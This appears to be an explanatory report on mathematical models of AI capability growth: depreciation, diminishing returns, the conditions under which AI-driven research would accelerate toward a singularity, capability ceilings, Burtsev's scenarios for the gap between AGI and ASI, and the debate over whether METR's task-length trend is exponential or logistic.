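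It is harder to establish how fast real models lose customers. Zhang and Zhang say they chose δ₂ to match the declining market share of older models such as GPT-3, but they give no usage figures. In *Scrapyard AI*, Böhlen and Krishna (2026) write that models now become obsolete within months and describe such models as "economically discarded rather than technically useless", but they give no data on users or prices.

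Replacement cost is a rough substitute. At the pace of algorithmic progress that Cunningham and colleagues report, the compute needed to recreate an existing model falls by about 60% a year, while the model itself stays equally capable. The model's price could fall more slowly if compute is scarce, or faster if rivals give away better models.

### Training from scratch

When a company trains a new model from random weights, the compute that went into the old weights does not carry over. Suppose it does one such training run a year, using 100 units of compute each time. After three years it has used 300 units, but only 100 of them went into its latest model. For compute in the weights, this amounts to a depreciation rate δ of 100% per generation.

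Retraining a model from scratch counts as a loss in the compute equation, but the company's best available capability does not fall, because the old model still works. The company also keeps its algorithms, code and cleaned data, and the old model can help produce training data for the new one. Retraining does take time, which delays each improvement.

Adding up past training runs distorts forecasts most when spending is flat. If every annual run uses the same compute, the total triples by the third year even though no model had more compute than the one before. If the runs grow by a factor of 2.5 a year, from 100 to 250 to 625 units of compute, the total is 975 and the latest run makes up 64% of it. The total and the latest run soon grow at almost the same rate, so forecasts based on either are similar.

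Zhang and Zhang's equation has this problem too. They base F on scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the compute and data used in its own training run. For a model trained from scratch, F should therefore give the level of capability, but their equation treats it as the amount added each year, as if each training run started where the last one ended.

### Harder-to-find ideas

Most models of AI research, including Burtsev's and Solomonoff's, leave out depreciation, presumably because their stock usually represents ideas or algorithmic efficiency. Using an idea does not use it up, and an old method still works after a better one replaces it.

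Many of these models do include diminishing returns, because ideas may get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Diminishing returns also slow growth, but they reduce new gains without reducing past ones. The table compares depreciation and diminishing returns with constant research effort. The depreciation column uses the earlier example without feedback, dA/dt = 20 − 0.2A, and the diminishing returns column uses dA/dt = 500/A. Both stocks start at 50 and at first grow by 10 a year.

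| Year | Depreciation | Harder-to-find ideas |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 5 | 82 | 87 |
| 10 | 93 | 112 |
| 20 | 99 | 150 |
| 50 | 100 | 229 |
| 15, if research stops after year 10 | 34 | 112 |

After five years the stocks differ by only 6%, so early data could fit either equation. Later, the stock with depreciation levels off, while the other keeps growing by ever smaller amounts. The difference is clearest when research stops, because only the stock with depreciation shrinks.

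When research effort keeps rising, depreciation still lets the stock eventually grow as fast as effort does, whereas harder-to-find ideas hold it to half that rate in this example. Raising the depreciation rate δ to represent harder research would therefore give the wrong long-run growth rate.

### When to include depreciation

Leaving depreciation out is reasonable when A is algorithmic efficiency on fixed tasks. Including a commercial loss by mistake can change the forecast from exponential growth to stagnation. In the linear model with investment of 20 a year, a starting stock of 50 and AI research that adds 20% of the stock each year, the stock reaches about 1,000 after ten years without depreciation and keeps growing exponentially. If the model includes the full 37% from Zhang and Zhang's formula, a rate that describes what customers will pay, the stock reaches 105 after ten years and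 levels off at 118.

A small loss of know-how matters much less here. With δ at 2% a year, the stock still grows exponentially and reaches about 860 after ten years. The loss could determine the outcome only if the AI's own contribution were also around 2% a year.

A forecast for one company needs to include the commercial loss, because falling revenue can end the company's investment. For the industry as a whole, much of what one company loses goes to its rivals or to customers as lower prices. In Zhang and Zhang's formula, the loss also depends on continued progress. If every company stopped improving at the same level, g and the gaps would be zero, leaving only the 8% in δ₀. They attribute that figure to writing off GPUs over five years, but writing them off evenly over that period would be 20% a year.

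A forecast that includes a halt in chip purchases needs a loss term for compute, and the form of that term affects the result. If a fleet has been growing by a factor of 2.5 a year and each GPU has a fixed service life of six years, the fleet loses only 6% of its GPUs in the first three years after purchases stop, because most of them were new. It loses 40% by year five and everything by year six. A constant loss rate of one-sixth a year would instead remove 39% in the first three years and leave more than a third of the fleet at year six. In a halt, owners would probably keep their GPUs longer than six years, since few of the chips fail and no newer ones would be available to replace them.

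## Diminishing returns and the threshold for accelerating growth

The power law dA/dt = kA^p lets the feedback exponent p vary, whereas the linear model held it at 1, which ruled out accelerating growth. If ideas get harder to find, p falls. Growth can still accelerate if p stays above 1, but with depreciation it does so only if A starts high enough.

### Solving the power-law equation

Dividing both sides of dA/dt = kA^p by A^p and integrating gives, for every p except 1,

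A(t) = [A₀^(1−p) + (1 − p)kt]^(1/(1−p))

where A₀ is the starting stock. When p = 1, the solution is an exponential.

| p | Solution | Growth | Each doubling takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A₀ + kt | Linear | Twice as long as the last |
| 0.5 | (√A₀ + kt/2)² | Quadratic | 1.41 times as long as the last |
| 1 | A₀e^(kt) | Exponential | The same time |
| 2 | A₀/(1 − kA₀t) | Accelerating | Half as long as the last |

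In general, each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. When p is above 1, the stock reaches infinity at

t* = 1/((p − 1)g₀)

where g₀ is the growth rate at the start. From 20% a year, this takes 5 years if p is 2, 10 years if p is 1.5 and 50 years if p is 1.1.

Near p = 1, whether growth is slower than exponential, exponential or faster makes little difference over the first decade. A stock of 100 that starts out growing at 20% a year reaches 619 after ten years if p is 0.9, 739 if p is 1 and 931 if p is 1.1. Only the stock with p = 1.1 reaches infinity in finite time, and it takes another forty years to do so.

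*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) uses the same formula as a bound. If capability A always grows at least as fast as kA^p for some p above 1, it reaches infinity by time t*.

### Jones's equation

The power law leaves open where p comes from. Jones's 1995 equation splits it into parts that have an economic meaning:

dA/dt = θE^λ A^(1−β)

E is research effort, such as the number of researchers, and θ is a constant for how productive research is.

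The exponent λ is the elasticity of progress with respect to current research effort. It is usually below 1 because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, which economists call stepping on toes. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers raises annual progress by 41%.

The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing the equation by A gives a growth rate of θE^λ A^(−β), so each doubling of the stock cuts the growth rate from a fixed research effort by a factor of 2^β. As the stock grows, the absolute yearly gain from the same effort still rises if β is between 0 and 1, but falls if β is above 1. The earlier example of harder-to-find ideas, dA/dt = 500/A, is Jones's equation with constant effort and β = 2.

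Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, solve the equation by tracking A^β instead of A. Over any period, A^β increases by βθ times the sum of E^λ. With constant effort, A^β therefore grows linearly, and A grows forever while its growth rate falls.

If effort E grows exponentially, efficiency A can grow exponentially too. Its growth rate, θE^λ A^(−β), stays constant only if E^λ and A^β grow equally fast. If effort grows at rate g, A must then grow at rate (λ/β)g. The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to research. If r is 0.5 and effort grows by 20% a year, efficiency grows by 10% a year. Cumulative effort eventually grows at the same rate as yearly effort, so r is also the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative effort.

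### When AI does the research

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, c. If A is the amount of research that each unit of compute yields, total research effort is E = cA. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = θc^λ A^(1+λ−β)

This is the power law with k = θc^λ and p = 1 + λ − β. Doubling A doubles the AI workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, but it also makes the remaining ideas harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. The growth rate therefore rises if λ is larger than β, which is the same as r being above 1.

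Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives this condition as necessary and sufficient for efficiency to reach infinity in finite time. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) derives the same condition and treats it as plausible but unproven. It also cites Davidson's name for the result, a "software-only singularity", so called because the amount of hardware stays fixed.

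The table shows four combinations of λ and β, each with efficiency growing at 20% a year when AI takes over the research.

| λ | β | r | p | Time to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 10 years |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 2 | 1.1 | 50 years |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | Never (exponential) |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Never (quadratic) |

The top two rows have the same r, but one takes five times as long as the other. The ratio λ/β determines whether growth accelerates, and the difference λ − β determines how quickly. An estimate of r alone therefore cannot give a date, even if the starting growth rate is known.

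The yearly gains shrink only if p is negative, which requires β to be above 1 + λ. An r below 1 is not enough by itself; if λ is 1, for example, r must be below 0.5.

The notation is easy to confuse because Ord writes r for the exponent this text calls p, and δ for the research productivity it calls θ. In the top row of the table, Ord's r would be 1.5 and Epoch AI's is 2. The threshold is 1 for both, so the two definitions give the same answer about whether growth accelerates but different distances from the threshold.

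### How far the condition r > 1 can be trusted

The condition depends on E = cA, which assumes that a 1% gain in efficiency is worth 1% more researchers. Cunningham and colleagues replace this assumption with a loop in which efficiency raises the capability of models and capability raises the pace of research. The strength of the loop is the product of the two elasticities. The total elasticity is this product plus the direct effect of A on further progress, which is 1 − β in Jones's equation. Growth accelerates if the total is above 1.

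For example, let β be 0.7, so the direct effect is 0.3, and suppose that 1% more capability speeds up research by 0.8%. If 1% more efficiency also means 1% more capability, the total is 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1 and growth accelerates. If it means only 0.5% more capability, the total is 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 and the growth rate falls, even though ideas are no harder to find than in the first case.

Tadepalli's objection to replacing quality with quantity also applies to the assumption that E = cA, under which a larger population of automated researchers is enough to raise E. He treats efficiency gains as equivalent to growth in that population, and separately models the gains that let AI do new kinds of research tasks.

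Epoch AI adds that the simple model overstates the case for a software singularity if research also needs experiments whose compute requirements do not fall. Holding compute fixed understates the case, since growing revenue could pay for more chips. Erdil and colleagues analyze a model in which output is AK^α, where K is capital. Output pays for more capital, and capital is the input to research. Growth then accelerates if r + α exceeds 1, so if α is one-third, r needs to exceed only two-thirds.

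Burtsev extends his model to several research organisations and finds that shared improvements can push the whole group past the threshold for self-amplifying progress even if no single member passes it. A laboratory that measured only how much its own improvements helped its later research could therefore find weak feedback and still be part of an accelerating industry.

### Adding depreciation to Jones's equation

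With a depreciation term, Jones's equation becomes

dA/dt = θE^λ A^(1−β) − δA

If B = A^β, this becomes dB/dt = βθE^λ − βδB. This is the linear model without feedback, with βθE^λ in place of investment and βδ in place of the depreciation rate, so that model's results apply to B.

With constant effort, the stock now stops growing at

A* = (θE^λ/δ)^(1/β)

In the earlier example, dA/dt = 500/A, a stock of 50 grew to 112 after ten years and 229 after fifty, with no upper limit. With depreciation of 2% a year, it reaches only 100 and 148, and it can never pass 158. Depreciation this small is hard to see in the first decade, but it eventually determines where growth stops. Doubling research effort multiplies the limit by 2^r. If λ is 1 here, r is 0.5, so doubling effort raises the limit by only 41%.

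If effort grows at rate g, A^β eventually equals βθE^λ/(λg + βδ). The denominator is constant, so A^β grows at the same rate as E^λ, and A grows at λg/β. The depreciation rate δ does not affect this growth rate. If λ is 1, β is 2 and effort grows at 20% a year, the stock eventually grows at 10% a year. Depreciation of 2% a year makes the stock 9% smaller than it would be without depreciation, and depreciation of 20% makes it 42% smaller.

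### The minimum level for acceleration

Depreciation has a larger effect when AI does the research and p is above 1. The equation is then

dA/dt = kA^p − δA

Gains and losses are equal when A is

A_c = (δ/k)^(1/(p−1))

If p is below 1, the stock settles at this level whether it starts above or below it. If p is above 1, the stock moves away from it. A stock below A_c decays towards zero because losses exceed gains, while above A_c gains exceed losses by a margin that widens as the stock grows.

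With k = 0.5, p = 2 and a starting stock of 1, the equation is dA/dt = 0.5A² − δA and A_c is 2δ. Writing the equation in terms of 1/A makes it linear. If δ is below 0.5, A reaches infinity after −ln(1 − 2δ)/δ years.

| Year | δ = 0 | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.4 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.73 | 1.14 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 2 | Infinite | 8.74 | 1.44 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
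| 3 | | | 2.38 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| 4 | | | 85 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| Reaches infinity after | 2.0 years | 2.2 years | 4.0 years | Never | Never |

With δ = 0.4, the stock grows by only 14% in the first year, but it is 85 times its starting size after four years and reaches infinity days later. Even at δ = 0.49, just below the value that stops growth, the stock reaches infinity in eight years.

The growth rate in this model is kA^(p−1) − δ, which rises with A if p is above 1. In that case, if capability is growing, its growth rate will keep rising, and constant depreciation cannot stop the growth later. This holds only without outside help, because while people still do much of the research, capability can grow even when it is below the level that AI could sustain by itself.

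Outside investment can raise the stock above that level. With δ = 0.6, A_c is 1.2 and a stock of 1 decays. Investing 0.2 a year would raise it past 1.2 in about a year and a half, after which its growth would keep accelerating even if the investment stopped. Hines had to assume such a threshold, but here it follows from depreciation and a p above 1.

Whether the threshold matters in practice depends on which loss δ represents. Suppose p is 2 and AI research initially adds 20% a year to the stock. Without depreciation, the stock reaches infinity after 5 years. A 2% loss of know-how delays this to 5.3 years, while the 37% commercial loss from Zhang and Zhang's formula makes the stock shrink from the start. Depreciation of algorithmic efficiency is probably close to zero, so the threshold is unlikely to prevent it from accelerating.

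### A threshold for capital

Capital does depreciate, and Jafari and colleagues give it an equation of the same shape:

dK/dt = aK^ζ − δK − χ

K is the capital available for building and running AI, a is the reinvestment rate (which they call r), and ζ plays the role of p. The last term, χ, is the cost of operating the AI and complying with regulations. This cost increases with the AI's capability. They find that capital can reach infinity only if ζ is above 1.

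Without operating costs, the capital threshold has the same formula as A_c. With a = 0.5, ζ = 2 and δ = 0.4, it is 0.8. An operating cost of 0.1 a year raises it to 1.0, so a company with a capital of 1 would stay at that level instead of growing to infinity in four years. If operating costs rise with capability, the threshold rises too, and a company could fall below it as its AI becomes more expensive to run.

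The framework also has a "critical manifold", a boundary between combinations of parameters where the total feedback elasticity is 1, counting the extra compute, data and energy that more capital provides. The boundary therefore corresponds to p = 1, not to a minimum level of the stock, so a company could be on the favourable side of it and still have too little capital to grow.

Two of the paper's results don't account for this distinction. Its worked example assumes that ζ is above 1 and a is above δ, and concludes that capital reaches infinity. But comparing a with δ is meaningful only once the units of K are fixed. With the numbers above and no operating costs, both assumptions hold, yet a starting capital of 0.5 still shrinks because it is below the threshold of 0.8.

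Its main theorem on capability has a similar gap. According to the theorem, a stock that starts below some level will reach infinity if growth above that level is at least as fast as a power law with p above 1. The case δ = 0.6 in the table is a counterexample. The stock would meet this condition above 2.4, where it would grow at least as fast as 0.25A², but a stock that starts at 1 decays and never reaches 2.4. The bound on the date is correct for a stock that starts above the level.

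The framework includes constraints that make it doubtful ζ could stay above 1. Chips and electricity get more expensive as orders increase, building quickly costs more than building slowly, and lenders limit how much a company can borrow. Jafari and colleagues conclude that, under these constraints, capital grows at most exponentially in the long run. Capability could still accelerate, because better algorithms might provide enough feedback without faster growth in capital.

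### A general test for reaching infinity

Ord gives a test for infinity that does not assume a power law. He starts from the more general equation dA/dt = f(A), where f can be any function. At level A, a small gain dA takes dA/f(A) years, so the time needed to climb from the starting level to infinity is

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity

The stock reaches infinity at t* if the integral is finite and f stays positive as the stock grows, but it is finite at every date if the integral is infinite. Jafari and colleagues use the same test, called Osgood's criterion.

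For f(A) = 0.5A², starting from 1, the integral is two years, which matches the table's value for δ = 0. The example with δ = 0.6 fails the test because f is negative at the starting level, even though it is positive and grows quickly above 1.2.

Ord's main example of acceleration without an infinity is f(A) = A log(A), using the natural logarithm. The growth rate is log(A), which rises without limit as A grows, so growth is accelerating. But the integral is infinite. Starting from 2, the first doubling takes 0.69 years, the second 0.41 and the third 0.29. The doubling times keep shrinking, but too slowly for their sum to stay finite. The solution is

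A(t) = A₀^(e^t)

A stock of 2 grows to about 7 after one year, 168 after two, 1.1 million after three and 27 quadrillion after four, and it remains finite at every later date. If its growth rate were instead proportional to A², with the same starting level and initial rate, the stock would reach infinity in 1.4 years.

Such an equation could arise if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution increased with the logarithm of the total, because researchers learn a little from one another. Ord notes that Ray Kurzweil suggested this form in 2003 partly because it avoids an infinity. The case is narrow because f could easily grow more slowly than A log(A) if researchers duplicated effort or ideas became harder to find, while raising the logarithm to any power above 1 would make t* finite. Ord argues that accelerating growth without an infinity becomes much more likely once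 the model includes the time needed to build each new system.

### What measurements of p can show

The elasticity of A log(A) with respect to A is 1 + 1/log(A), which is always above 1 but falls towards 1 as the stock A grows. At A = 1,000 it is about 1.14, higher than the constant elasticity of A^1.1, which is 1.1. Yet a stock with dA/dt = A^1.1 reaches infinity in finite time, while one with dA/dt = A log(A) does not. An elasticity measured at one level of A therefore shows only whether growth is accelerating at that level. As Ord points out, whether the stock would reach infinity in finite time depends on the whole function, including levels that no AI system has reached.

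Jafari and colleagues propose estimating p over a moving window of data and testing whether it is above 1. A positive result would be evidence of acceleration during that window. If the test fails to show that p is above 1, and growth also stays within certain physical bounds, they treat this as certifying that no singularity will occur. But noisy data make it harder to show that p is above 1, so a laboratory with poor measurements would meet the first condition more easily than one with good measurements.

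The choice of scale matters less for whether a quantity goes to infinity than for whether its growth accelerates. A quantity and its logarithm can have different values of p, but both go to infinity at the same time, so Ord's test gives the same answer for both.

### Where the model stops applying

In the example without depreciation, dA/dt = 0.5A², the stock becomes infinite after a further 2/A years. When the stock is 100 times its starting level, about a week remains. At a million times, about one minute remains, and the AI would have to double its efficiency in about 30 seconds. No laboratory could test and deploy a new system that quickly, so the equation must fail before the stock becomes infinite, and some other limit would take over well before then.

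If the equation holds up to a capability of 100, t* is still a good estimate of when capability reaches that level, because the stock reaches 100 after 1.98 years and infinity after 2.00. But t* can't be used to predict how far capability rises afterwards, which depends on whatever limit takes over.

The limit could be a ceiling on capability, or p could fall below 1 as the easiest improvements run out. Cunningham and colleagues call a period of acceleration that ends this way a growth spurt and consider it notable even though it is temporary. Burtsev likewise finds that increasing research difficulty can end self-amplification. This cannot happen in Jones's equation, because λ and β are constants.

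A fixed supply of electricity does not by itself prevent modeled capability from reaching infinity in finite time. Jafari and colleagues cap the growth rate of capability A at Φ(A) times the rate at which a facility can process information, which depends on its power, cooling and bandwidth. This rules out infinite capability in finite time if Φ grows no faster than in proportion to A. But if each unit of processing produced improvement in proportion to A², the equation would still reach infinity with constant power. The result therefore depends on how much a more capable system can learn from the same amount of computation, which cannot be determined from electricity use alone.

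For some measures, an infinite value would be unremarkable. Ord gives the example of the average time a system works before making a mistake. If the system's success rate rises to 100%, this time becomes infinite, even though the system has become perfectly reliable at only one kind of task. METR's time horizon is similar. A model that could complete tasks of any length in METR's test set would have an infinite time horizon but might still learn slowly or lack creativity. Infinite algorithmic efficiency, however, would be remarkable, because it would mean doing unlimited research with a finite number of chips.

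## Ceilings that slow growth down

A ceiling is a level that capability cannot pass however much anyone spends, at least until someone finds a new method. It differs from diminishing returns, which slow growth without stopping it, and from depreciation, which stops growth at a level that more investment can raise.

### The logistic equation

The simplest equation with a ceiling is exponential growth multiplied by the factor 1 − A/K:

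dA/dt = gA(1 − A/K)

K is the ceiling and g is the growth rate far below it. To solve the equation, define z as A/(K − A), the ratio of the capability reached to the capability still to come. Then dz/dt = gz, so z grows exponentially, and converting back to A gives the logistic curve:

A(t) = K/(1 + ((K − A₀)/A₀) × e^(−gt))

The exponential term shrinks towards zero, so A levels off at K. The yearly gain in A increases until the turning point, A = K/2, and shrinks afterwards. The growth rate, g(1 − A/K), falls from the start and is down to g/2 by the turning point.

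When the stock is at 1% of its ceiling, its growth rate is 1% below the exponential rate g. If g is 20% a year, the stock grows at 19.8%, a difference far too small to see in any measure of AI capability. In the table, the stock starts at 100, g is 0.2, and the ceiling varies.

| Year | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 10,000 | Ceiling of 100,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
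| 5 | 232 | 267 | 271 | 272 |
| 10 | 451 | 695 | 734 | 739 |
| 20 | 858 | 3,555 | 5,182 | 5,460 |
| 30 | 978 | 8,030 | 28,766 | 40,343 |
| Turning point | Year 11 | Year 23 | Year 35 | Never |

After five years, the stocks with ceilings of 10,000 and 100,000 differ by less than 2%, so early data are almost useless for estimating the ceiling. A wrong estimate affects predicted dates less than predicted levels, because a ceiling ten times higher delays the turning point by only about 11.5 years in this example. If capability grew tenfold a year, the delay would be one year.

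### Ceilings on accelerating growth

The same factor can slow accelerating growth:

dA/dt = kA^p(1 − A/K)

When p is above 1, the growth rate rises and then falls. With p = 2, the growth rate peaks when the stock reaches half the ceiling, and the yearly gain peaks at two-thirds of the ceiling. The next table compares p = 1 and p = 2 for a stock that starts at 1, initially grows at about 50% a year and has a ceiling of 100.

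| Time to rise | p = 1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 10 | 4.8 years | 1.8 years |
| From 10 to 90 | 8.8 years | 14 weeks |

With p = 2, most of the growth happens in a few months, and the plateau follows soon after the first visible slowdown. The stock reaches half the ceiling after 2.05 years, close to the 2.00 years it would take to reach infinity without a ceiling, so the ceiling hardly changes when the rapid growth happens.

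Ord writes damped growth as dA/dt = f(A) − f(A)²/K. Growth stops where f(A) equals K, so K is not itself the capability ceiling. For example, if f(A) = 0.5A² and K = 5,000, capability levels off at 100. His more general version is dA/dt = f(A) − g(A), where the damping term g starts near zero and rises to equal f at some level of capability. That could happen because the system has little left to improve, or because it has become so large and complex that further progress is difficult. In the second case, growth could stop well before the system is the best possible.

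The speed of growth can also have a limit. A maximum yearly gain would turn accelerating growth into linear growth, and a maximum growth rate would turn it into exponential growth. Ord thinks a maximum growth rate is particularly likely, because each new system takes some minimum time to build. He finds it plausible that an explosion would first settle into fast exponential growth and later approach a ceiling.

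### What could set the ceiling

Ord lists six kinds of ceiling, from the most distant to the nearest.

| Ceiling | Why capability would stop there |
|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | Even a perfect reasoner needs experiments and cannot predict chaotic systems |
| Physical resources | The solar system has one star, and expansion beyond it would be slow |
| Hardware | The best silicon chip may be far below the physical limits of computing |
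| Algorithms | The best neural network may be far below the best possible program |
| Training data | The available data lack much information, especially what people cannot put into words |
| The starting system | The first AI in the chain may have flaws that stall its successors |

Ord points out that an explosion in AI capability might stop far short of omniscience, and that different explosions might stop at different levels. People who discuss self-improving AI often picture an end result close to omniscience because they assume that only the first ceiling matters. The ceilings for hardware, algorithms and data depend on current methods, so an invention could raise them.

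The data ceiling may apply only to some skills. Much recent progress relied on reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and Ord suggests that performance may level off where no such check exists. For checkable work, any ceiling still seems distant. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data in autumn 2026 and saw no major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data for the next 12 months. METR had little confidence in this conclusion, having changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the review.

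### Burtsev's hardening frontier

In Burtsev's model, AI's help with research and the difficulty of further progress both rise with capability. Its law of motion is

dx/dt = b × (1 − x/X)^β × e^Φ

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x | Capability, as the logarithm of the fall in the cost of a fixed set of tasks |
| b | The baseline pace of research (Burtsev writes r) |
| X | The frontier, or the highest x that current methods can reach |
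| β | How sharply research gets harder near the frontier (unrelated to Jones's β) |
| e^Φ | The factor by which AI multiplies the pace of research |
| a | The proportional rise in research productivity per unit of x, if none of it is lost |
| χ | The share of that rise, from 0 to 1, that reaches the next system |
| σ | The proportional fall in research productivity per unit of x as research gets harder |

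Burtsev calls χ "operational closure", which is different from autonomy. χ can be high even when people stay heavily involved, provided they evaluate and adopt the AI's contributions efficiently. It is low in a fully automated process if most of the output fails testing.

The reproduction number compares the help with the difficulty:

R = χa/σ

Suppose that χ is 0.88, a is 3 and σ is 2.5. If x rises by 0.01, AI's extra help speeds up research by about 2.6%, and the added difficulty slows it by 2.5%. R is 1.06, so the pace increases slightly. Since x is a logarithm, when x rises faster, the growth rate of efficiency increases. In natural-log units and with no delay, the feedback exponent p is 1 + χa − σ, so R = 1 and p = 1 are the same threshold.

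The baseline pace b does not appear in R, so hiring more human researchers does not change the threshold. Neither does the delay before one improvement helps with the next, though the delay limits how fast amplification can be.

With the frontier factor (1 − x/X)^β, the difficulty is

σ = β/(X − x)

This goes to infinity as x approaches X. As long as a is finite, R must eventually fall below 1, however strong the feedback was earlier. R can also start below 1 and rise, because χ increases as AI takes on more of the research process. Growth can therefore amplify for a time and then stop amplifying. Capability does not fall when this happens, but it approaches the frontier more and more slowly.

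### Burtsev's scenarios

Burtsev sets current capability at 0 and the frontier at 1. He puts artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence, at 0.5 and artificial superintelligence (ASI) at 0.8. The scenarios differ only in the value of a. The column for R follows from his formula for χ, which rises from 0.5 today towards 1.

| Scenario | a | R is above 1 | Years to AGI | Years to ASI | Gap in years |
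|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | Never | 24.0 | 96.0 | 72.0 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | Never | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| Weak amplification | 3 | From x = 0.11 to 0.30 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| Transient takeoff | 6 | Until x = 0.67 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| Rapid transition | 15 | Until x = 0.87 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 0.45 |

Feedback cuts the gap between the two thresholds from 72 years to under half a year. It changes the second date much more than the first because its effects compound over time. Feedback also speeds up progress when R never reaches 1. In the smooth scaling scenario, R peaks at 0.18, but ASI arrives 22 years sooner than without feedback.

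These parameters are illustrative. Burtsev states that no direct measurements constrain a, β or how fast χ rises. He chose the baseline so that AGI arrives in 2050 without feedback, broadly in line with two expert surveys. The experts presumably expected AI to help with research, in which case the baseline already includes some feedback.

Much of the 72-year gap between AGI and ASI comes from the assumed shape of the frontier. Without feedback and with β = 2, the time to reach x is 24x/(1 − x) years. Raising the ASI threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 would lengthen the gap to 192 years. With the threshold at 0.8, β = 1 and AGI still 24 years away, the gap would be 32 years. The finding that stronger feedback shortens the gap more than it shortens the wait for AGI is more credible than any of the dates.

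Burtsev adds a separate limit for physical infrastructure. In his illustration, ASI needs 100 times as much effective compute as AGI, and the supply of compute grows 25% a year. If the supply when AGI arrives is eight times what AGI needs, the remaining 12.5-fold growth takes about ten years. This does not affect the weak scenario, where the gap between AGI and ASI is already longer. Burtsev does not apply the limit to the rapid scenario, but there it would stretch the gap from under half a year to ten years. Growth of 25% a year is slow by recent standards. If hardware spending and compute per dollar grew as Genewein and colleagues project, the gap would be about two years, still four times as long as without the limit.

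### The dispute over METR's task lengths

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the time horizon, the length of task that models can complete, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a logistic curve to the same kind of data for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point, after which growth slows, falls on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

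A logistic curve levels off at twice its height at the turning point. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of about 110 minutes and GPT-5, released in August, 137 minutes. The fitted curve therefore implies a ceiling of roughly four hours.

The logistic curve typically misses the data by about 5 minutes, compared with 18 for METR's exponential. But Ge and colleagues minimised errors in minutes, whereas METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon. The longest horizons dominate a fit in minutes, because a 10% miss counts about 4,700 times as much for a 137-minute horizon as for a 2-minute one. The logistic curve also has an extra parameter. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that they tested the curves only on the data used to fit them. They present the plateau as a plausible alternative to exponential growth, not as a forecast.

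In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR says a logistic curve is a poor fit because it has seen no sign of growth slowing down. METR also says that when the data cover only the left side of the curve, small differences in the data can produce wildly different ceilings. The second point is a good objection to a four-hour ceiling, but it applies equally to any claim that the ceiling is far away.

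Later measurements settle the matter for this particular curve.

| Model | METR's estimate published | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 h | 5 h to 66 h |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a work week | |

METR published the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 almost seven weeks before the paper appeared, but Ge and colleagues did not include it. It would not have been decisive, because METR (2026) warned that the true figure could be 3.5 or 6.5 hours. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is stronger evidence, because even the lower end of its interval is above four hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The figure for GPT-6 Astra is about ten times the implied ceiling. It comes from Faisal (2026),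 *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, which cites The Information.

The growth rate also does not fit a logistic curve, in which doubling times lengthen from the start. The measured doubling time has shortened from seven months in METR's original paper to about 3.6 months in the November 2026 figures that Faisal reports.

Ge and colleagues' second model multiplies a curve for base models by a curve for reasoning, the ability that OpenAI's o1 introduced in 2024. The base curve reaches its turning point in November 2024 and the reasoning curve in June 2026. The model stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, so Claude Opus 4.6 hardly tests it, but GPT-6 Astra does. A seven-month doubling time from GPT-5 would give a horizon of about seven hours in July 2026. Because reasoning is already at its turning point by then, the model allows little more than one further doubling,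 and GPT-6 Astra's horizon of a work week is well beyond that. *Position*, a later version of the paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, still argues that the turning point has passed.

Tests have ceilings too, so the exact horizons warrant some caution. In January 2026 METR (2026) reported that its suite had relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do, and by May it considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable. If a model solves almost every task, the test cannot set an upper limit on its ability. METR added much longer tasks for its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), so the later figures do not come from the same test as the earlier ones.

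Progress may be slower on messier work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed evaluations for METR staff, who judged none of them useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that the length of real tasks AI could do inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend implies. The first finding is poor performance at a single point in time, and the second is slower growth over four months, so neither shows a ceiling.

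### Ceilings that move

A new method can raise a ceiling before capability reaches it. In Burtsev's model, this lowers σ and can restart amplification. In his weak scenario, R has fallen to 0.74 at x = 0.5. If a new architecture then moves the frontier X from 1 to 1.5, R rises to 1.49. Progress could therefore come in several bursts, each ending as one set of methods approaches its ceiling.

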